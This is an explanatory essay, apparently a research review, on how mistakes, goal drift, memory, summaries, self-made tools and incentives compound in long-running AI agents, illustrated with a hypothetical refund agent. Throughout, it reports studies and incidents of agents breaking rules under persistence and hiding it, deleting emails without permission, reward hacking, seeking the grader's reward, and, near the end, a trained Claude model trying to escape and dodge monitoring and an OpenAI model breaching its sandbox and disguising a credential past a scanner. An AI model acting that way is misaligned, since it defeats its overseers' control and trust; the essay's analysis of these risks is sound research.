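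In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) measured such carried errors directly. He gave Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, a ledger task of 400 steps. At each step, the model had to number the record, add two integers, copy some text and report whether it had seen the record's code before. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never got the record number wrong. Serval then replaced one record number in the model's history with one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When he put the correct number before each later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in every run.

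The count also went wrong easily when no error was planted. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant office prose and invented codes before each step, the model miscounted in 20 of 20 runs. In one of his two sets of runs, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong number, but addition errors did not clearly increase. Inserting a list of codes the model had already seen helped it recognise duplicates, but the count still went wrong in every run. Repeating the task's rules before each step also made the results worse. In all eight runs that tested this, the model made an error in recognising duplicates within 25 steps. This is a concern for a retailer that hopes to make its agent follow the refund policy by repeating it, although Serval's 8-billion-parameter model, which ran without reasoning, is much weaker than the models businesses now use.

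Another of Serval's results shows how easily we can mistake a harder task for feedback. The rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to about 1.1% after it. But the hardest duplicates, which repeated a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier, could only appear late in the run. When a code repeated one from 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed the repeat no more often after step 200 than before. It did report new codes as duplicates far more often, perhaps because it had more codes to confuse them with.

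### Why a shorter context can help or hurt

If old mistakes cause new ones, deleting the old text should help. It did in Sinha and colleagues' task, where they kept only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma 3 12B. The shorter they made this window, the longer the model lasted.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found the opposite. When she shortened the context but kept the number of steps the same, success fell faster as tasks got longer. Each doubling of length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 with the shortened context and by 0.44 with the full one. Her study covers nine models and 10,664 runs on four synthetic tasks. In three of them, the model keeps account balances, tracks a variable through a series of assignments, or applies a sequence of edits to a text. In the fourth, an agent follows a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one.

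The two tasks require different information from earlier steps. To continue a running sum, the model needs only the latest total and the dictionary, so everything older is either useless or harmful. Mittal's shortened context carried some state forward but dropped much of what the model had worked out, and she attributes the damage to this loss. Most of the refund agent's claims are like the running sum, since last week's decisions have little bearing on whether today's parcel arrived, but earlier decisions do matter when a customer claims twice for the same parcel. Serval's reminders suggest handling both cases by clearing the old conversation and supplying the facts that still matter from an exact record, such as the retailer's payment database.

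Mittal also found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. This is consistent with errors making further errors more likely, but she planted no errors, so she cannot separate that effect from other causes. Some of the fall may come from wrong values that models carried forward. For instance, in the editing task, one bad edit spoils every later result even if the model makes no further mistakes.

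The models are also weak by current standards. The three proprietary ones were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the smallest open one had 1.2 billion parameters. On the link-following task, seven of the nine models always succeeded on chains of two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time on chains of sixteen.

Mittal's projections for longer tasks are unreliable. She says she projects from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, using the formula for independent steps. That formula gives about 2% for eight steps (0.61^8) and practically zero for a hundred, but she reports 42% and 24%. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could produce such figures, because the most reliable combinations would account for most of the average at long lengths, but she describes them as projections from the mean. The measured fall from 0.58 to 0.44 does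 not depend on these projections.

### Drift from an assigned goal

Past mistakes in addition can make a model add badly, but it is still trying to add. It would be more worrying if an agent's history changed what it tries to do. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* using a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told an agent either to maximise the fund's profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned. Each step was one quarter of trading. The two goals required different stocks, so the researchers could use the agent's purchases to measure how far it had drifted from its assigned goal. A score of 0 meant that the agent followed its goal as closely as it did in an undisturbed run, and 1 meant maximum drift.

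In one experiment, agents told to maximise profits or to minimise emissions received emails and news stories over 30 quarters that pushed them towards the other goal but never ordered them to switch. All four models drifted. When the goal was stated plainly, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. A more emphatic system prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly in every case.

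Another experiment tested more directly how an agent's own past affects it. The agent's lasting goal was to cut emissions, but its prompt put profits first until the fund reached a set size. The longer this first phase lasted, the worse agents were at switching back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, and drifted only slightly, by failing to sell some it already held. In general, agents drifted more by keeping investments they should have sold than by making bad new ones. Similarly, a refund agent might stop making unauthorised refunds but leave a bad standing arrangement in place.

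Arike and colleagues then tried to find the cause. When they replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction could not explain it. When they replaced the agent's past replies with a nonsense sentence, drift rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that models copy patterns in their earlier behaviour. But an agent that copied the nonsense would make no trades and so receive the maximum drift score, even if it had not adopted the profit goal. Most of the relevant correlations were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

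They also had two models swap histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to buy the wrong stocks when it continued from GPT-4o mini's first phase. Most of these differences were not significant either, but they prompted a larger test.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The newer models all kept to the profit goal through 30 quarters of pressure to abandon it, apart from minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, drifted, which suggested that better models had solved the problem.

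The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 quarters, during which it drifted, and gave its context to a newer model for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, generally further. With reasoning switched on, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini ran the fund for 32 quarters with a temporary goal and then for ten more quarters before the handover. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters of taking over.

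This can happen outside a laboratory. A retailer might replace a cheap model with a better one mid-run, or have the cheap model handle routine claims and pass difficult ones to the better model along with the conversation so far. Tests of the better model with a clean context would not show how it behaves after such a handover.

The design somewhat overstates how much the models' goals change, because a model that takes over inherits a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, and the drift score counts those stocks until the model sells them. In the 32-quarter version, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Some of these failures came from confusion about the instructions. GPT-5-mini, for example, recovered fully only when the prompt stated that existing investments counted as part of the budget. All the handovers in the simpler version came from a single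 GPT-4o-mini run.

A further experiment removed the weaker agent. Each model pursued profits for 15 quarters, and then the researchers edited the system prompt to read as if it had always asked for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximising profits. Claude with reasoning switched well to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. An agent's own history can outweigh its current instructions, although silently editing the prompt makes that history confusing to interpret.

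The results were milder in a simulated emergency room, where the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and staff pressed it to treat the sickest first. Of the models that inherited GPT-4o-mini's context from the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B showed notable lasting drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than running a portfolio. Many people would call the drift in this scenario an improvement. Goal drift measures departure from an instruction, and whether that does harm depends on the instruction.

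### When the agent changes its surroundings

Feedback can also pass through the agent's environment. If word spreads that the refund agent pays doubtful claims, customers will send more of them, and the agent will make more unauthorised refunds even if the harness wipes its context every night.

*State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, formalises this loop as a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the probabilities of the next state. An agent's actions can move the system into a risky state, which can make further risky actions more likely. The paper reports that this happened with current agents in a test modelled on traffic monitoring. The test shows that the loop is possible, but not how common or strong it is.

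*The Missing Boundary* (2026) measures the second half of the loop. In 1,200 runs with five models across six kinds of work, the experimenters varied whether the agent's constraints had degraded and whether an unsafe action was available. When an unsafe action was available, degrading the constraints raised the share of runs in which the agent crossed a boundary by 45.7 percentage points. No agent crossed a boundary when no unsafe action was available. An agent's present circumstances clearly can change its conduct, but the experimenters set those circumstances themselves, so the result does not establish how often an agent's own actions bring them about.

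### Do slips in arithmetic carry over to values?

An arithmetic error and a policy violation could share a mechanism, since in both cases the model may be continuing a pattern in its context. The trading experiments make this more plausible because Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept following its old goal after the prompt changed, which looks a lot like how Sinha and colleagues' models repeated their errors.

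The comparison has limits. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and be honest, and that training may help models resist a bad example in a way they do not when adding numbers. Profit and low emissions are both acceptable goals, and the agents received them in a sentence of the prompt. Arike and colleagues note that they did not test goals a model acquires in training. An agent's slide from one assigned goal to another does not show that it has become more willing to lie or steal.

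Reasoning protected agents less completely in the trading simulation than in the running sum. Qwen3's reasoning models ignored a history of wrong sums, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning often identified the right goal after a handover and still failed to pursue it fully. This mismatch also makes drift harder to detect. In Arike and colleagues' runs, the older models' statements about their goals matched their behaviour fairly well, so an operator could have learned something by asking. With the newer models, an operator might have heard the right goal from an agent that still held the wrong stocks.

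The evidence supports only the conclusion that an agent's history can change how accurately it works and which of two permitted goals it pursues. Whether one dishonest or unauthorised act makes the next more likely is still open, but a planted-error experiment could test it. The retailer could give its agent the same claims with either a clean history or one containing an unauthorised refund, and compare the slip rates. Because the refund agent's slips are rare, the experiment would need about 235,000 steps in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000. Detecting a rise to 6 in 10,000 would take only about 22,000 steps in each group. One agent would need 110 days to complete a group's steps, while a hundred simulated agents would need little more than a day.

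## What memory and self-made tools carry forward

If the harness clears the refund agent's context every night, yesterday's decisions can no longer serve as examples. But the agent keeps its notes and any scripts it has written, and these can carry a mistake or a correction through the whole month.

### How an exception becomes a practice

Persistent memory works as a cycle. After a task, the agent decides whether to record what happened and, if so, shortens it to a summary or a general rule. When a new task arrives, the harness searches the memory for similar cases and puts the closest few into the context. The model then acts with this context, and the outcome may become the next record.

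Bias can enter when an agent records, summarises or retrieves a memory. Suppose a customer reports a missing parcel that the carrier lists as signed for. The signature turns out to belong to a neighbour who has since moved away, so a manager approves a refund as an exception, and the customer leaves a five-star review. The agent records the case as a success because of the review. It records few of the similar claims it declined, since those ended in silence or complaints. Its summary reads "signed for but not received: refunded, customer very happy" and omits both the neighbour and the manager. A week later, another customer makes the same complaint, but the signature is their own. The agent's search returns the earlier note because the complaints are worded alike. The agent pays, this customer is happy too, and the memory now holds two precedents. By the end of the month, the agent routinely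 refunds such claims, although nobody changed the policy.

A simple model shows which part of the cycle raises the refund rate. Suppose the memory starts with ten records of such claims, nine declined and one refunded. For each new claim, the agent retrieves one record at random, copies its decision and stores the result (a Pólya urn). With copying alone, the expected share of refunds stays at 10% however long the agent works, but individual agents come to differ widely. In the long run, about 4% of them refund more than 30% of such claims, and 37% refund fewer than 5%. The average rises when the agent is more likely to store refunds than refusals. If it stores every refund but only half of its refusals, refunds typically fill half the memory after a few hundred claims, and their share keeps rising towards 100%.

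Real agents also copy, though less mechanically than this. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied one agent that queried hospital records, one that planned a car's path and one that classified network attacks. The more a new task resembled the one in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembled the recorded output, whether the record was good or bad.

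### Misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent tries to improve itself. It tests four ways this can happen: retraining the model, accumulating memory, making or adopting tools, and rearranging the workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer).

In one memory test, a coding agent worked through a set of software bugs for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. It was then asked to write malicious code. A second memory test used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and customer ratings, to check whether agents would take a shortcut that had earned high ratings but harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In the workflow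 test, a program optimised a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds.

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After | After, with a cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding strategies in memory | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Past cases and ratings in memory | Harmful shortcuts taken | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

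The prompt for the memory tests told agents to treat memories as references, not rules, which reduced the damage but left most of it in place. The optimised workflow looked harmless because it only generated three answers and combined them, but the combining step favoured the most detailed answer, which tended to be the most harmful one when the request was malicious. Retraining, which unlike the other three routes changes the base model itself, also made models less safe. Further safety training raised the share of safe answers in one of them only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

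The 71.8% measures how easily a misleading history can sway an agent, not how often such histories arise, because the researchers wrote them. To see whether one could arise by itself, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became unsafe, so a check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with high ratings. This is the nearest result in the literature to a measured version of the refund agent's story, but it comes from a single simulated service desk.

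Several of the same researchers repeated the tests on 11 newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Without memory, ten of the models took no harmful shortcuts in the customer-service cases, and the other took them in 10%. With misleading histories, ten of the 11 took them in 90% to 100% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none in any of the four domains, so not every model has this weakness. The sales results are harder to interpret because the ten susceptible models already behaved badly in 40% to 80% of those cases without memory.

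A cautionary prompt again had mixed effects. It cut GPT-5.2's rate of harmful shortcuts from 100% to zero in sales but left it at 100% in customer service. Two other models' rates in sales rose by 20 percentage points, although with 40 cases over four domains, that is only about two cases per model.

### When the remembered tasks were harmless

Harmless experience can also make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents collect experience only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. All seven models carried out more of the harmful requests than before, on all three benchmarks. On a set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17% to 23%.

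Longer prompts could have caused the rise, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. In this comparison, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful browser requests at first, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the memories mattered. Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to a bias towards acting, because records of completed tasks consist almost entirely of ways to get things done. Retrieving more memories at once made GPT-4o even less safe.

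Part of the rise comes from agents becoming more competent. When the researchers read cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, they found that some agents had previously failed only because they formatted their actions wrongly. Memories that corrected the format explained between 18% and 39% of the changed cases in the household tasks, depending on the model. An agent that is safe only because it cannot format its actions correctly will become less safe as it learns, regardless of what its memory contains about risk.

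Storing refusals as well as completed tasks limited the rise in unsafe behaviour, but GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. The refund agent would, in the same way, turn away honest customers.

### What summaries leave out

Compaction creates a related problem even if the agent keeps no notes between sessions, because the summary can preserve the task but omit a rule.

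Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for approval before acting. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction and a prompt to continue, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the researchers restated that instruction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell to 13. The remaining cases suggest that a summary can also mislead through what it keeps. In one session, the summary had turned the request for suggestions into a task of deleting emails.

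The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked them to break those rules. None did while the rules were in the context, but after the context was compacted into a summary once, they broke them in 30% of episodes. GLM-5.1 broke no rules in the main test when it worked from its own summaries. In a smaller test on five company rules, it broke them 53% of the time with summaries by DeepSeek's model and 7% of the time with its own. Restoring the missing rule to a summary brought GLM-5.1's violations back to zero.

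Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules and by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not destroying a production database. Models learn the general norms in training, but they know a company's rules only from the context. The tests used very short summaries, which are more likely to omit a rule. Compaction did not affect rules in a system message that the harness preserves. The refund agent's written policy would be safe in such a message, but compaction could drop a manager's message on day 6 asking it to check with her before refunding signed-for parcels.

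Frontier models also lose rules on realistic long tasks, though some lose far fewer than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents three rules against cheating. Summaries were missing an average of 0.9 rules after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth, even though the prompt asked the model to preserve constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely returns.

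Even so, rule loss didn't explain the cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. For the two models with the longest contexts, compacting more often made no measurable difference to task scores, so an operator who watched only the scores would miss the lost rules. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can rediscover what it was building by reading its own files, while a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

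In the terms used here, a lost rule causes drift without compounding, because no earlier refund has to go wrong. If compaction removed the manager's instruction at the end of day 10 and the per-step rate of unauthorised refunds rose tenfold as a result, the refund agent would make 0.2 of them on average before the loss and 4 after it.

### Scripts that repeat a flaw

Many agents also write their own tools. Suppose that on day 4 the refund agent writes a script for missing-parcel claims that checks the order number and the amount but not the carrier's signature. If the agent handled each claim afresh, it could notice the signature each time. Once it relies on the script, the model never reconsiders the missing check. If the script handles two claims a day for parcels that were signed for, the agent pays all of them, or 52 by day 30. The formula for independent steps doesn't apply here because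 all 52 errors have one cause, which also means that correcting one line would prevent all later ones.

Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but carried a hidden risk, such as an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time, averaged over eight models. In about half of these failures, the tool itself was flawed. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without the checks the new task required. For example, one agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and reused it on medical records, where the ages and postcodes it left behind could still identify patients.

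In the tests by Liu and colleagues, newer models reused tools unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every misleading history, did so in 40%, and a reminder about security made no difference. Yet the same kind of reminder cut its acceptance of outside software containing hidden malicious code from 86% to 3%. This may be because a model has an obvious reason to suspect outside software but not its own earlier work.

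Tools can also make agents safer. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes small programs to detect unsafe actions, stores them and adapts them to new cases. More than 20% of these safety tools had vulnerabilities when first written. Among programming tools written by DeepSeek's model, an independent check by a second agent, followed by repairs, reduced the share with vulnerabilities from 45% to 8%, as judged by another language model. Accumulation added little, as the system's overall detection score fell only from 0.91 to 0.89 out of 1 when the researchers stopped it from combining new tools with old ones.

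### What decides whether memory helps

Memory usually makes agents better at their tasks, which is why developers add it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared several memory designs using three models and three benchmarks. Agents that stored either raw records or general rules beat a standard agent without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The paper's title fits a narrower result, that agents storing both did worse than agents storing only the records in seven of the nine combinations.

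The researchers suggest that an agent can relearn a bad rule from its own records. The rule leads to a bad action, the agent stores a record of that action in memory, and it later derives the same rule from the record. If so, deleting the original rule would not be enough. The associations they found between earlier and later rules fit this account but do not prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

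How strictly an agent selects its records makes a large difference. Xiong and colleagues gave each agent a small initial memory and compared four policies for adding to it. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards.

| What the agent adds to memory | Success on hospital-record queries | Success on driving | Success on network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
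| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that match the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored every result did worse than agents that added nothing to their memory, and agents that stored only correct results did best throughout. Using a language model to judge which results to store helped greatly with hospital records but made the driving agent worse than one with a fixed memory. Like that judge, businesses will often have to assess results without knowing the correct answers. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes that developers have automated the reuse of memory faster than the checks that would make it trustworthy.

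When feedback rewards the wrong behavior, agents carry forward worse memories. *MemEvoBench* tests models whose memories already contain misleading advice, over three rounds of related questions. Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers 82% of the time in the first round and 81% in the third. When simulated users praised risky answers and complained about cautious ones, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 83% to 90% over the same rounds. A tool for correcting memories worked well on advice but less well on remembered workflows. With Qwen3-235B, safety instructions and the tool together cut unsafe answers in the third round from 77% to 17%. They cut unsafe actions based on remembered workflows only from 83% to 70%.

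Agents can repair their own memories when a fault has visible effects. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that made many attempts at programming problems and passed lessons from one to the next. On one problem, its digest kept only the first line of each report, which was always the same preamble, so the lessons were empty. The agent noticed and switched to keeping a line that described the change. Exposure to useful material can also help. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own standing instructions during that time. When four models then adopted one agent's rewritten instructions, all four fell for fewer hijacking attempts, probably because discussion of security was unusually common on the site.

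The refund agent's errors are harder to see. A customer who receives money by mistake rarely complains, and the five-star review makes the error look like good service. The retailer could compare each refund with the policy and the carrier's records before the agent stores it as a precedent. Even a check that caught only half of the wrong refunds would reverse the trend in the simple copying model. If the agent stored every refusal but only half of the refunds, the share of refunds in its memory would fall towards zero.

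## How goals and obstacles push behaviour in one direction

The five-star review in the refund agent's notes makes its memory misleading, and it also rewards the agent for paying refunds. A reward like this pushes every decision in the same direction, so its effects add up. Over a long run, even a weak push can matter more than large random errors, which partly cancel out.

### Why a small bias outgrows random error

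Suppose the refund agent also decides how much to pay for damaged goods. Its amounts are typically €10 too high or €10 too low, with equal chance. If the errors are independent and each has size s, the total after n decisions is typically off by about s√n. After 100 decisions that comes to €100, compared with €1,000 if every error went in the same direction.

If each decision also has a bias b of 20 cents in the customer's favour, the bias contributes bn to the total after n decisions. It grows to equal the random error when bn = s√n, or n = (s/b)². Here b is 0.02s, so this happens after 2,500 decisions.

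| Decisions | Typical total from random error | Total from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | €0.20 |
| 100 | €100 | €20 |
| 2,500 | €500 | €500 |
| 6,000 (one agent, one month) | €775 | €1,200 |
| 6,000,000 (1,000 agents, one month) | €24,500 | €1,200,000 |

The random errors also hide the bias from an auditor. The average error over k decisions has a standard error of about €10/√k, so a bias of 20 cents is two standard errors above zero only once k reaches 10,000. One agent doesn't make that many decisions in a month. A retailer with 1,000 agents could pool their decisions, but somebody would still have to work out the right amount for each of 10,000 decisions.

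A constant bias makes errors accumulate without making later decisions worse than earlier ones. The comparison with noise applies only to errors that can offset each other. No later act can undo a password leak, so the number of leaks grows in proportion to n even without an incentive to leak. An incentive increases the harm from such acts by raising their rate per step.

### When a measure replaces the aim

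An agent usually works towards something its operator can measure, which is rarely exactly what the operator wants. The retailer wants correct decisions, but reviews measure whether customers are happy. Refunding a valid claim achieves both, but customers also praise refunds they weren't owed and complain when refused, so an agent guided by reviews will err towards paying. The refund agent that IBM found is an example, if the press accounts are accurate.

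Reward hacking is when a system scores well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. The term came from training, but in 2024 Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that a language model can also do it during use, while its weights stay fixed, which they called in-context reward hacking. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote Twitter posts to make them more engaging, with the earlier versions of the posts in view. The posts became more engaging and also more toxic. In another, simulated tools returned errors, such as an insufficient balance when the agent tried to pay a bill, and some agents responded by moving money without the user's authorisation. The models tested are now old, but the argument that tests without feedback will miss such behaviour still holds.

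The changes in the rewritten posts compound because each version starts from the last. In the damaged-goods example, suppose the bias starts at zero and praise raises it by a hundredth of a cent with each decision. The total cost after n decisions is then about gn²/2, where g is the increase per decision. This is €1,800 after 6,000 decisions and €7,200 after 12,000, so a run twice as long costs four times as much.

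Feedback can also come from equipment. In the CNBC story that Știrile ProTV summarises, John Bruggeman, the security chief of the technology company CBTS, describes a drinks manufacturer whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels. The system treated the labels as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production, and the company ended up with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. If the extra cans carried the same labels, each batch would have prompted the system to order more.

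Agents can behave this way even when they understand their rules. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses 40 simulated tasks in which a performance target conflicts with a rule, and tests whether agents knowingly break the rule to improve their measured performance. Nobody in these tasks asks for a violation. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) gives agents explicit limits, such as a budget or a prohibited tool, and compares their behaviour under low and high pressure. In one of its low-pressure examples, the agent recognises that it cannot reach the goal within the limit and declines.

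### What persistence does to a blocked task

An agent that meets an obstacle can give up, try another permitted approach or break a rule. Suppose that on each attempt it gives up with chance q, breaks a rule with chance v, solves the task legitimately with chance g, and otherwise tries again. The chance that it ends by breaking a rule is

v / (v + q + g)

The table keeps v at 1% throughout. The figures are illustrative.

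| | Chance of a broken rule if the agent often gives up (q = 50%) | Chance of a broken rule if it rarely gives up (q = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted solution exists (g = 10%) | 1.6% | 8.3% |
| No permitted solution exists (g = 0) | 2.0% | 50% |

The persistent agent is no more likely to break a rule on any one attempt. But when no permitted solution exists, it makes 50 attempts on average instead of two, and half of its runs end in a violation. Training a model not to give up can therefore make it much more dangerous on such tasks, even if its chance of breaking a rule on each attempt stays the same.

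Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested persistence on tasks of this kind. They built seven simulated organisations, including a retailer, a hospital system and a university, with staff directories, chat histories and internal documents. In each of 97 scenarios, a well-meaning user asks for ordinary work and leaves, but the agent cannot finish the work without breaking a rule. For instance, a payment may need two signatures and have only one, while everyone who could provide the second is away. The best an agent can do is complete the permitted part and report back.

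The researchers ran each task with and without persistence. In the persistence runs, the instructions told the agent to finish the task, and if it stopped early, the harness told it to continue, up to six times. These reminders stated that they came from the software, not the user. In the other runs, the task ended when the agent stopped. Code then checked whether the agent had altered something the rule protected.

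Across 12 open models, agents broke rules stated in internal documents in an average of 32.2% of runs without persistence and 43.6% with it. When the user stated the same rule in the request, the rates were 4.7% and 8.5%. Models varied widely. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 90%.

The agents had nearly always seen the document rules they broke. In 87 of 98 sampled violations under persistence, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. Agents most often cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule, and they most often overrode it by using an emergency option in circumstances it was not meant for. Many then concealed what they had done. The six models with the most violations disclosed them in fewer than half of the sampled runs.

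Every task in this benchmark is in the bottom row of the table above, so the 43.6% figure is weak evidence of how often agents break rules when a permitted solution exists. Lee and colleagues also tested no proprietary models, and they induced persistence with prompts rather than training. The results are still relevant to where a retailer puts its refund policy, because an agent may read the policy in a company document, copy it into its reasoning and then give more weight to the request to clear the day's claims.

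### How training can supply the push

In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, assigns the rewards. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model act identically, so developers cannot tell them apart by their scores.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated reward-seeking from following the leadership's preferences by changing what models believed. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a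 coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that acts only on the leadership's preferences should break the promise more often when the leadership prefers completion, while a model that seeks reward should break it more often when the grader rewards completion.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that contained no safety training.

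| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The differences are more informative than the individual rates, because the documents drew attention to honesty and seem to have made both versions somewhat more honest overall. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences also tended to gain influence during training, while preferences that the documents attributed to other parties gained little or none. Training that rewards cheating strengthened the effect. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points, and 86 in versions that had learned to cheat on tests.

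Nobody released these versions of o3, and the upward trend varied by task. The results still show an unusual kind of bias, which follows whatever the model believes will score well rather than a fixed direction, such as towards refunds. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a deployed model as a possible grader. A customer's star rating might work the same way, but they did not test this.

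In a related experiment, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 of its own training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to escape its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved nearly as badly. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment measures the model's willingness to take these actions, not whether they would succeed.

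Such environments can enter ordinary training by accident. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems including cheating, broken tasks and faulty configuration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In February, the company had discarded three days of training on one model, partly because the model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer.

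### What laboratories saw in real use

OpenAI's long-running model is an example of how an agent can behave when it is less likely to give up. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. It had been instructed to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest instructions were to submit them publicly. According to OpenAI, the model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the environment that was supposed to block outside access, then submitted its work publicly. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up on the submission.

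In this case the agent put a document ahead of its user's instruction, whereas the agents in Unfinished-Bench did the opposite. Deference to one source of instructions cannot explain both results, but a bias towards the fuller version of the task could, since in each case the agent followed the instruction that required more work.

The same model also tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked a credential the model was using, the model disguised it to get past the scanner. This purpose was explicit in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. Incidents like these led OpenAI to pause access to the model.

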